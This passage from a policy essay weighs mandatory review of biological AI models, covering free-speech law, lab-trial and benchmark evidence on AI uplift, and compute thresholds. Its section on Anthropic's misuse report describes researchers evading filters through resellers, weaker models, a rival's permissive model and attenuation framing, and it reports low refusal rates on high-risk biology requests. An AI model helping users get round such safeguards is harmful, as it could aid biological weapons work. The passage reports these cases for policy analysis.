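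The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and treated posting the code on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

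It is uncertain how far the argument that code is speech helps the developer of a biological model. A programmer can learn from reading source code, but nobody can learn an idea by reading a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Courts have also let governments regulate what software does. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, although it accepted that the program was speech. No appeals court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech.

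Even if releasing a model is protected speech, a judge might allow a restriction to prevent a catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Supporters of review could cite this as proof that free speech has limits when it involves weapons of mass destruction. Opponents would point out that the government dropped the case a few months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere.

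The Constitution therefore doesn't clearly rule out every kind of review, but it gives Congress strong reasons to draft any review requirement carefully. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film-licensing board, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove its case there. The 2024 proposal for model review sets no deadline and does not say who would have to go to court. A bill that met the *Freedman* standards would be considerably more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

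Restricting as little as possible would also help. A law that applied only to a model's weights would still let scientists publish articles explaining how the model works. DNA screening raises few of these problems because it regulates the sale of a physical product.

### Open science

Many developers would not be satisfied with publishing only the article. Curtis and colleagues report complaints that journals undermine reproducibility when they publish studies without code or weights. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 this way in 2024, scientists protested in an open letter, and Google DeepMind then promised to release the weights within six months.

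Scientists have reason to value openness, because protein-design software has already produced useful medicine. South Korea and Britain approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine containing computationally designed proteins, which outperformed AstraZeneca's vaccine in clinical trials. Curtis and colleagues also cite EVEscape, a model that predicts how a virus will mutate. They say it does this faster, more cheaply and more accurately than laboratory methods, and might have given early warning of new coronavirus variants.

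Opponents of mandatory review also argue that almost any ability a reviewer might worry about is also useful. A model that predicts how tightly a coronavirus binds to human cells could identify dangerous variants, but could also help scientists develop treatments. Cancer drugs and vaccines raise similar difficulties. A cautious agency could find a reason to delay much good research, and the patients who would have benefited are much harder to identify than the victims of an attack.

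The best reply is that the proposal would exempt nearly all of this work. RoseTTAFold used a tiny fraction of the compute that would trigger review. EVEscape was trained on pre-pandemic data on viruses, and it too would be exempt if those data were widely accessible. This should reassure the people who build such models, but it raises a doubt about the rule, since a model that predicts how a virus will escape immunity is close to what reviewers are supposed to examine.

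Developers are divided. Curtis and colleagues surveyed people at a Rosetta conference in Copenhagen and then the wider community online. About half of the respondents had come across at least one published article whose safety or security implications worried them. They differed widely on whether security could ever justify restricting a protein-design tool, but most did not believe the reasons developers had given for restricting tools so far. Some suspected that companies used biosecurity as an excuse to protect commercial interests. Baker and Church had a similar worry, and wanted funders and journals to discourage the practice.

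This distrust is a problem for voluntary restraint as well as for regulation. When a company says it withheld a model's weights for safety, outsiders have no way to check. An independent reviewer with no commercial interest could confirm that the danger was real, or tell the company that it had no good safety reason to keep the model closed. Curtis and colleagues asked for more transparency about biosecurity decisions, though not for such a reviewer. Publishing the reviewer's reasons would provide some of that transparency.

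Delay remains a serious objection. During an outbreak, waiting a few weeks for an agency could cause more deaths than the review was likely to prevent. Congress could set a short deadline, let a developer publish if the agency missed it, and allow emergency sharing with laboratories that work on vaccines. The agency would then have to let through any model it hadn't finished reviewing, but that seems acceptable if only a handful need review each year.

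### Compliance costs and large companies

Complying with a rule often costs a small organisation about as much as a large one. A laboratory with six employees might have to fill in the same forms and run the same tests as a company with thousands, but only the company already employs lawyers to handle the requirements.

The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule gives a rough idea of what compliance would cost. If 15 companies, the most that officials expected, had split the estimated 5,000 hours of work a year equally, each would have spent around 330 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. At $50 an hour, that is more than $16,000. An AI company could easily absorb that, but it is more than the roughly $10,000 it cost to train RoseTTAFold. The estimate covers answering questions but not testing a model for dangerous abilities.

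If the rule drove universities out of the field, the remaining companies would have less competition and more influence over the regulator. Vance's warning about incumbents applies to that outcome, but not to the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would spare universities the cost of review by leaving out most biological models.

Exempting developers with little revenue would not solve the problem, because a cheap model trained on sensitive virus data is what the 2024 proposal is meant to catch. Government funding would make more sense. CAISI could run the tests itself and ask the laboratory only for the model and a description of its training data. Most developers could use a short form to find out within minutes that their model was exempt. These measures would cost public money, but not much if the class of models stayed as small as its supporters promise.

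DNA screening has compliance costs too. Esvelt told *Science* that the November policy would create a huge amount of work for university biosafety officers, and a small supplier will have to pay for verified software and eight years of records. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage, among the risks of screening policy. Anyone who rejects model review because it would burden universities and favour established companies has to explain why the same objection doesn't rule out screening. The best explanation is probably that screening protects against more kinds of attack for the money, since it applies to dangerous orders whether or not the customer used AI.

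## How much current AI adds to biological danger

Opponents of mandatory review say nobody has shown that AI makes a biological attack more likely. Supporters say the models are improving too quickly for governments to wait for proof. Researchers have tested fairly directly whether chatbots increase this risk, but they have tested biological AI models much less directly.

The results are easy to misread because they measure different things. A chatbot may answer difficult questions about viruses, but a beginner who reads the answers may still fail in the laboratory. To carry out an attack, a beginner who succeeds with equipment and materials that researchers supplied would still have to obtain everything without attracting attention, make enough of a working pathogen and release it. Nobody can ethically test whether someone could do all this, so any estimate of the danger has to combine evidence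 about the earlier steps with a good deal of judgement.

### Chatbots outscore virologists

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote the questions about practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment has failed, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and no others. Guessing hardly helps, since there are 16 ways to mark four statements and 1,024 to mark ten.

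On the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

Models that anyone can download have since passed o3's score, although on a revised version of the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accompanied the release of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and compares it with 12 other open-weight models. On the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 edition, for which the expert average is 21.1%, Beam scored 52% and a model called GLM-5.2 came top with 56.4%. The other 172 questions need images, and Reflection AI left them out. It also ran three related tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit:

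| Test | Subject | Expert reference score | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | Practical virology | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens of biosecurity concern | 31% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% |

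The experts' scores look poor partly because the virology test is marked harshly, giving no credit to someone who judges seven statements correctly and one incorrectly. In practice, a virologist can also look at the cells, repeat the experiment or ask a colleague. But the models are marked the same way, and their lead over the experts is too large to dismiss. Anyone with enough computing power to run one of these models can now get written virology advice of a quality that once required access to a specialist.

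Many of the models also answer questions they should probably refuse. Reflection AI gave them 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse under SecureBio's policy for general users. Beam refused 64.6% of them. Ten of the 13 models refused fewer than 36%, although an answer counted as a failure to refuse even if it was wrong.

Some newer tests require the model to do the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives general-purpose models software tools and sets them tasks that combine biology with programming, such as designing fragments of DNA. The leading models matched or beat human experts, although so few experts took the test that the exact rankings are uncertain. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. This result is important because a robot can replace some of the manual skill that beginners lack, though someone still has to own and stock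 the robot.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether LLMs' knowledge helps beginners. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

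Half the participants could use the internet but not AI. The others could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off. The staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The trial used harmless materials to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Its three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

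Too few people succeeded for the trial to show much about whether AI made a difference, though the result is often summarised as showing that it made none. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

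The partial results favour AI. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded around six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

They then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. For the core sequence, they estimate a multiplier of 1.32, which would have raised the internet group's 6.6% to a little under 9%.

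Participants had trouble getting good help from the models, which often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. Beginners would have struggled to notice these errors. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in seeing how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like.

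The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and let participants attempt the tasks separately. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks, could not work on the tasks outside the sessions and could not ask anyone for help. A determined group might take a year and recruit someone with training.

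Beginners gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, the novices with AI outscored the experts. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the users made the results worse. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

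### What has changed since mid-2025

The models used in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old. Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available when the trial was more than half over. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, although Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running some.

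Reflection AI has published a much smaller exercise, in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Scientists reconstructed the virus years ago, so the exercise did not require any new discovery. Ten participants used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a strong open-weight rival. An expert marked the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory.

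Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The exercise compared two models with each other but had no group using only the internet, so it could not measure what either model added to a search engine. The high score also deserves more attention than the averages, because a government worried about terrorism cares about the most successful person in a large population. Twenty participants are too few to show how common such a person would be. Still, most participants made no real progress even on paper, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any beginner with a chatbot can now plan a pandemic.

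Other evidence suggests that AI may help trained people more. In a planning exercise described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with AI averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Experts judged none of the plans fully workable. Chan and colleagues cite research in which leading models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate instructions are much more useful to someone who can already carry them out than to the beginners in the laboratory trial.

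### How the companies rate their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies that set precautions for each level of biological capability. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first used this designation in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice in this way. It gave GPT-5 the same designation the following month.

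Anthropic uses two thresholds. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judges that the model has not reached CB-2.

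These designations are best read as a company's decision about how careful to be when its tests no longer give a clear answer, though readers sometimes take them as findings that a model is dangerous. The companies choose the tests, run most of them and set the pass mark. Their incentives are mixed. A low rating makes a model easier to release, while a high one advertises the model's power and may support the company's arguments for regulating its rivals.

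Reflection AI uses a different standard. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that releasing the model would not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. This standard is reasonable for a single developer, because withholding Beam would achieve little if a more capable model were already available. But if every company compares its new model only with competitors' releases, open-weight models could become steadily more dangerous without any single release counting as a material change. An outside reviewer could instead compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before chatbots. OpenAI's definition uses the tools available in 2021.

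### Scientists who got round Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers some evidence on whether anyone with access to dangerous pathogens wants a chatbot's help, which tests and trials cannot show. It describes five cases in which researchers in countries that Anthropic does not serve used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. The company believes it is the first to share such evidence from its own platform.

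In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, better at spreading and evading immunity. The application presented the work as civilian, but a military institute was to carry it out. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of life scientists. The company banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer also used another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

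Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models because the filters on stronger ones block such work, and Anthropic thinks the models provided mostly clerical help. In a third, more ambiguous case, a customer of a different reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application, in about an hour, on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned toxins that might become either medicines or weapons.

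Anthropic says it does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries for that reason. Knowing which genetic changes would let bird flu spread among mammals could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also help someone make one. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard the cases as evidence that attacks using Claude are imminent.

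Outsiders cannot check this account, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of its conclusions, including the case for offering advanced biology assistance only to verified customers. Even so, the cases help explain why someone able to develop a biological agent would bother with AI, a question Curtis and colleagues raised. At least some scientists who work with dangerous viruses, whatever their purposes, evidently find chatbots useful enough to evade controls in order to use them.

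The chikungunya case also shows that one company's refusals can send a user to a competitor. This supports common rules, but an American law would not bind a foreign developer.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

Nobody has run a trial like the one with beginners for biological AI models. The most striking result is a laboratory demonstration from September 2025, in which researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors hope to use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics.

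The researchers based the designs on a small natural bacteriophage that biologists have studied for decades. They tested about 300 of the genomes, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of the 16 outcompeted the natural virus in laboratory tests.

This was the first time anyone had used AI to write whole viral genomes that worked. Writing a genome is much harder than designing a single protein, because a change that improves one gene can break another. Pannu told Congress that the result was an early demonstration of how people will use AI to design pathogens.

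Evo's design of working bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, is much weaker evidence about viruses that infect people. The natural bacteriophage the designs were based on has about 5,400 letters of DNA, whereas the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters of RNA. Evo's developers had also left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The difference in testing matters even more. Scientists can quickly see whether a bacteriophage kills bacteria in a dish, so they could tolerate a failure rate of around 95%. A virus that grows in human cells in a dish may not spread from person to person, and no safe experiment would settle whether it does, so someone trying to design a pandemic virus would have much less to guide them.

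Six months earlier, the National Academies had published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025), the study of biological models that Biden's order had requested. The committee concluded that existing tools could design relatively simple things, such as toxins, but had limited ability to make a known pathogen more harmful, because traits such as virulence depend on many genes and on the host. No available tool could design an entirely new virus, and the data needed to train one did not exist. The committee also pointed out that somebody would still have to make any design in a laboratory. It advised the government to watch for new datasets that might change these conclusions.

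The bacteriophage result does not contradict the committee, because the researchers worked from a natural template rather than inventing a new kind of virus. But it does bring AI closer to that ability. A committee writing today would probably have to explain why success with bacteriophages would not carry over to simple animal viruses. Part of the answer would be that good data on those viruses are scarce or that developers have chosen not to use the data.

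Later assessments are similarly cautious. In December 2025, Pannu listed several abilities of current models that people might misuse, including designing new outer shells for viruses and forecasting how a pathogen will evolve. She attributed these claims to the models' developers and outside researchers, and said current models still had significant limitations. Nine months later, Chan and colleagues knew of no working human pathogen that AI had designed.

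### When a chatbot runs the biological tools

Biological AI tools have mainly been useful to experts because they take skill to use, but chatbots are starting to remove this barrier. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could operate specialised protein-design tools on tasks from viral protein design. The results suggest that leading models can reduce the expertise needed for significant parts of that work. However, the models had some help setting up the tasks, so it is not yet known whether they could plan and complete the whole process alone. The study also did not measure how much better people perform with the models than without them.

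The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining chatbots with biological models may create abilities that are not apparent when evaluators test each separately. The Forum represents leading AI companies and helped to fund the trial with beginners. Its warning is a problem for any law that treats the two as separate classes. A reviewer might reasonably clear a protein-design tool because only experts can use it, and a few months later a better chatbot might let many more people use it.

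### What the evidence means for each side

Opponents of review can fairly say that chatbots did not turn beginners into capable virologists in 2025. If the pooled estimate is roughly right, AI is unlikely to have multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6. Claims at the time that chatbots had enabled ordinary people to make pandemic weapons were wrong, or at least went far beyond the evidence.

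The trial does not support the broader claim that AI adds little to biological danger. It tested beginners, not trained scientists, and used models that developers have since replaced. It also did not test biological AI models, which are the main target of the 2024 proposal for review. A legislator who rejected the proposal because of this trial would be relying on evidence about a different technology.

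Supporters of review can't infer a serious risk of attack from exam scores. The virology test shows that expert advice is no longer scarce, but the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong between getting good advice and producing a working virus. The bacteriophage result shows that biological models are improving in a way that matters, but it doesn't indicate whether or when they will be able to design a virus that spreads among people.

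The evidence better supports the more modest case for required testing, because models keep improving and the people most likely to benefit from them have been studied the least. It does not settle whether an agency should be able to block a release.

The case for mandatory review of chatbots is also weaker in one respect than the exam scores suggest. People can already download models that outscore virologists, so an agency would achieve very little by blocking a new model merely for knowing a lot of virology. It would have to look for abilities that existing models lack, such as guiding a trained but inexperienced biologist through a whole project or running design tools without supervision.

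Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would help to settle how much that matters, especially if it included biology graduates as well as beginners. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of how much AI helps biology graduates.

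## Whether training compute identifies the dangerous models

Required testing helps only if it covers the dangerous models. Most of the rules and bills so far would select models by training compute. This works tolerably well for chatbots but much less well for biological models, where the largest training runs have not clearly produced the most worrying abilities.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute with one line of arithmetic:

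training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of data that a model processes, such as part of a word in a chatbot's training text, one amino acid in a protein or one letter of DNA. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by a number and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more.

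Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At six operations per parameter per letter, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which agrees with the figure the developers report.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024) gives the training figures for xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap. The model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 10^23 floating-point operations.

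The developers used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. At the full speed that Heim and Koessler assume in their example, those chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, more than five times the total from the formula. Chips rarely run at full speed, and some may have been idle, so a cloud company's rental records would give officials only an upper limit on the compute used. In this case, that limit is higher than the compute used for Evo 2.

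Counting only unique tokens also underestimates training compute when a model reads its data more than once. EvolutionaryScale reports that the largest version of its protein model ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train and drew on 771 billion unique tokens. Putting those tokens into the formula gives only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, because the model read its data more than twice on average. A rule therefore has to count a token every time the model reads it.

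The table compares these models with the three thresholds. It also includes RoseTTAFold, using the upper estimate from Moulange and colleagues, and Google's general-purpose Gemini Ultra, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) treats as the largest model of 2023.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
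| RoseTTAFold | 3.7 × 10^20 at most | 0.4% | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times | 6% | 0.6% |
| ESM3 (largest version) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times | 11% | 1% |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times | 22% | 2% |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | Not a biological model | 5 times | 50% |

The old biological threshold of 10^23 would have covered Evo 2, ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM-100B, but an American rule would have had little hold over xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was built in China. Reaching 10^26 would take about 45 times the compute used to train Evo 2, so the 2024 *Science* proposal has to rely almost entirely on its test for sensitive data.

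Even a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have missed the only version of ESM3 that anybody could download and alter, while covering the largest version, which EvolutionaryScale kept on its own servers. When the company announced the model in 2024, it published the weights of only a small version, with 1.4 billion parameters. If that version had been trained on as many tokens as the largest one, it would still have used only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

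Specialised models may not reach 10^26 for some time. The largest biological runs in Epoch AI's 2026 database are still around 10^24, about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading general-purpose models. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, a successor to Evo 2, which appeared in February 2025, would have crossed 10^26 by about the end of 2026. Villalobos and Atanasov found that growth was fastest between 2017 and 2021 and then slowed.

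### Where the three thresholds came from

Regulators set the thresholds for general-purpose models by looking at the best models of the day. As Heim and Koessler describe the choice regulators faced in mid-2024, a threshold of 10^26 would apply only to models trained with more compute than any that developers had officially reported, while 10^25 would also include the leading models already in use, such as GPT-4. A lower threshold would give a wide margin of safety but would burden developers whose models might turn out to be harmless.

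Biden's order set its compute threshold above existing models, which made sense if officials thought those models were safe enough and wanted early warning about the next generation, whose abilities nobody could predict. The European Union set its threshold low enough to cover the leading models, on the view that they might already show signs of dangerous abilities. Neither threshold marks a point at which models become dangerous.

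The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler read this as a standard that rises as the best models improve, so the Commission would have to raise the compute threshold too.

The order gives no reason for setting the biological threshold at 10^23, and no published work appears to connect that amount of compute with any particular biological ability. There is a sensible case for a threshold lower than the general one of 10^26, because specialised tools need much less compute. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that these tools typically use about a hundredth as much as general-purpose models. Applying that ratio to 10^26 would give 10^24, which is ten times the order's biological threshold.

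Officials most likely put the threshold near the top of the field, as they had for general-purpose models. A few months after the order, Epoch AI found that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded 10^23 and that more than a dozen other models had used at least a tenth of that amount. Officials therefore seem to have chosen 10^23 because it would cover very few models. That is a reasonable way to start collecting reports, but weak grounds for deciding which models need permission.

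The order also applied the lower threshold only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, and experts disagreed about which models qualified. Halstead counted three models above 10^23 in 2024, including Galactica, a Meta language model trained on protein databases as well as scientific text. Epoch AI thought Galactica probably fell outside the rule because biology made up a minority of its data.

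This left a large gap. Epoch AI estimates that training a general-purpose model with 10^25 FLOP uses around ten trillion tokens. The main public databases hold roughly seven billion distinct protein sequences, or perhaps two trillion tokens at a few hundred amino acids each. A developer could have included all of them in the training data without reaching the general threshold or making the model "primarily" biological. The *Science* proposal partly fixes this by requiring "very large quantities" of biological data instead of a majority, but its 10^26 figure would still exempt the same model.

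### The case for counting compute anyway

Heim and Koessler begin their defence of compute thresholds by arguing that every other measure is worse in some practical way. Developers can lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without losing much general ability, but if they cut training compute and keep the same methods, they get a worse model. Companies also plan big training runs carefully because they are expensive, so a developer can hardly claim to have crossed the threshold unexpectedly.

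Training cost rises with compute, so a compute threshold also spares small developers without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and $7 million for 10^25. Hardly any university could pay either sum.

By the same arithmetic, a biological model trained with 10^23 operations would cost only about $70,000, which a single research grant could cover. Heim and Koessler describe their rental price as optimistic, and the figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments. Epoch AI puts a run of 10^24 in the "high millions of dollars", about ten times what Heim and Koessler's rate implies. But even if a run of 10^23 cost several hundred thousand dollars, many laboratories could afford it, and the price keeps falling. Heim and Koessler cite research that found that the computing power a dollar buys from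 AI chips doubles about every two years. A fixed biological threshold would therefore cover more and more groups without compliance staff.

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter because they think cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. Under that rule, a compute threshold can justify notification and testing, along with a few precautions, such as better protection against theft, that the developer may drop if the tests find no dangerous capabilities.

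The US Environmental Protection Agency screens polluted land in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then fully assesses the ecological risk. The comparison makes compute look like a slightly better indicator of danger than it is, because a contaminant causes harm directly, whereas compute is several steps away from any harm.

Mandatory review of the kind proposed in *Science* would follow this rule, because the restrictions would depend on an evaluation. But Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, other things being equal. A review that delays publication burdens a developer much more than notifying the government does, which suggests a threshold of around 10^26. A threshold that high covers no specialised biological models. It is hard to see how a threshold based on compute alone could avoid this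 problem.

### How many models would cross each threshold

An agency can review only so many models well. In April 2025, according to Kumar and Manning, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26. They forecast much larger totals by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, middle estimate | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
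| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

To make the forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year. They then estimated how much of it would go to training released models, and divided that amount between large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. They warn that their data leave out many less prominent models, which would make the forecast too low. But the totals also include models that developers release only in countries where the rule doesn't apply.

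Nearly all of these would be general-purpose models. Only some would have been trained on very large quantities of biological data, as the first test in the *Science* proposal requires. Nobody can say how many, because companies rarely disclose their training data. If Congress dropped the data condition and kept the 10^26 compute threshold, a biosecurity agency could end up reviewing dozens of chatbots and no genome models.

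Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their middle forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A biological version would currently sit at about 2 × 10^23, a tenth of Evo 2's compute and close to Biden's figure. This would keep an agency's workload predictable, but whether a model was covered would depend on how large other models were, not on how dangerous it was. If a company trained a genome model with ten times Evo 2's compute, the rule would no longer cover ESM3, even though ESM3 would be no safer than before.

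A fixed threshold can go out of date in either direction. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute, so the threshold should come down. But cheaper chips let smaller developers train models above the threshold, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless, so perhaps it should rise. Heim and Koessler would let regulators move it either way. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let officials only raise it, which could ease the burden on developers but would not account for more efficient training.

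### Whether more compute makes biological models more dangerous

Regulating models by training compute assumes that more compute makes them better at dangerous tasks. For chatbots, researchers have measured scaling laws that relate compute quite closely to a model's error rate. There are exceptions, including a few tasks on which performance fell as models grew, then improved as they grew further. Heim and Koessler found little comparable research on biology. They think data quality matters much more for specialised tools, and were unsure whether a compute threshold for biology made sense at all.

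Some evidence suggests that larger protein models perform better. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that protein language models had benefited greatly from increases in size, and xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed Meta's smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks. But the two models came from different laboratories that used different data and designs, so compute may not explain the whole gap.

Comparisons within one family of models are more informative. Meta trained ESM-2 in several sizes on much the same data, and the larger versions predicted the shapes of proteins better. But on ProteinGym, a public benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations, the version with 650 million parameters has scored slightly higher than the one with 15 billion, which took roughly twenty times the compute to train. Predicting mutation effects is closer to what biosecurity researchers worry about than predicting protein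 shapes. Most of the benchmark covers non-viral proteins, so the result may not hold for viruses, but it weakens the case for a rule that assumes models improve steadily with scale.

Epoch AI, which usually puts training compute at the centre of its work on AI, reached a similar view in its 2026 report on biology. It plays compute down partly because the designs of biological models vary so much that compute is hard to estimate, but mainly because progress seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data. It adds that compute "might be even less relevant" to abilities that people could misuse. This is expert judgement rather than an experimental result. Nobody appears to have published a study measuring dangerous abilities in biological models trained at increasing sizes, which is the evidence most needed to justify a compute threshold.

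### Fine-tuned models, compute spent in use, and agents

Many developers of biological models fine-tune an existing model and never do a large training run. In Epoch AI's database, 253 of the 1,196 models are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of those started from ESM-2. The largest ESM-2 model took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, and fine-tuning adds little to that. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14% of the original compute. These 58 models would therefore almost certainly fall below Biden's threshold, whether or not officials counted the compute used to train ESM-2.

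Fine-tuned versions of Evo 2 are harder to classify. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original training compute, which for Evo 2 would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold. If only the fine-tuning counts, a laboratory could add sensitive virus data to Evo 2 without any obligation to the government. Counting the original training as well would put every group that adapts Evo 2 over the threshold, including groups that study crops such as wheat.

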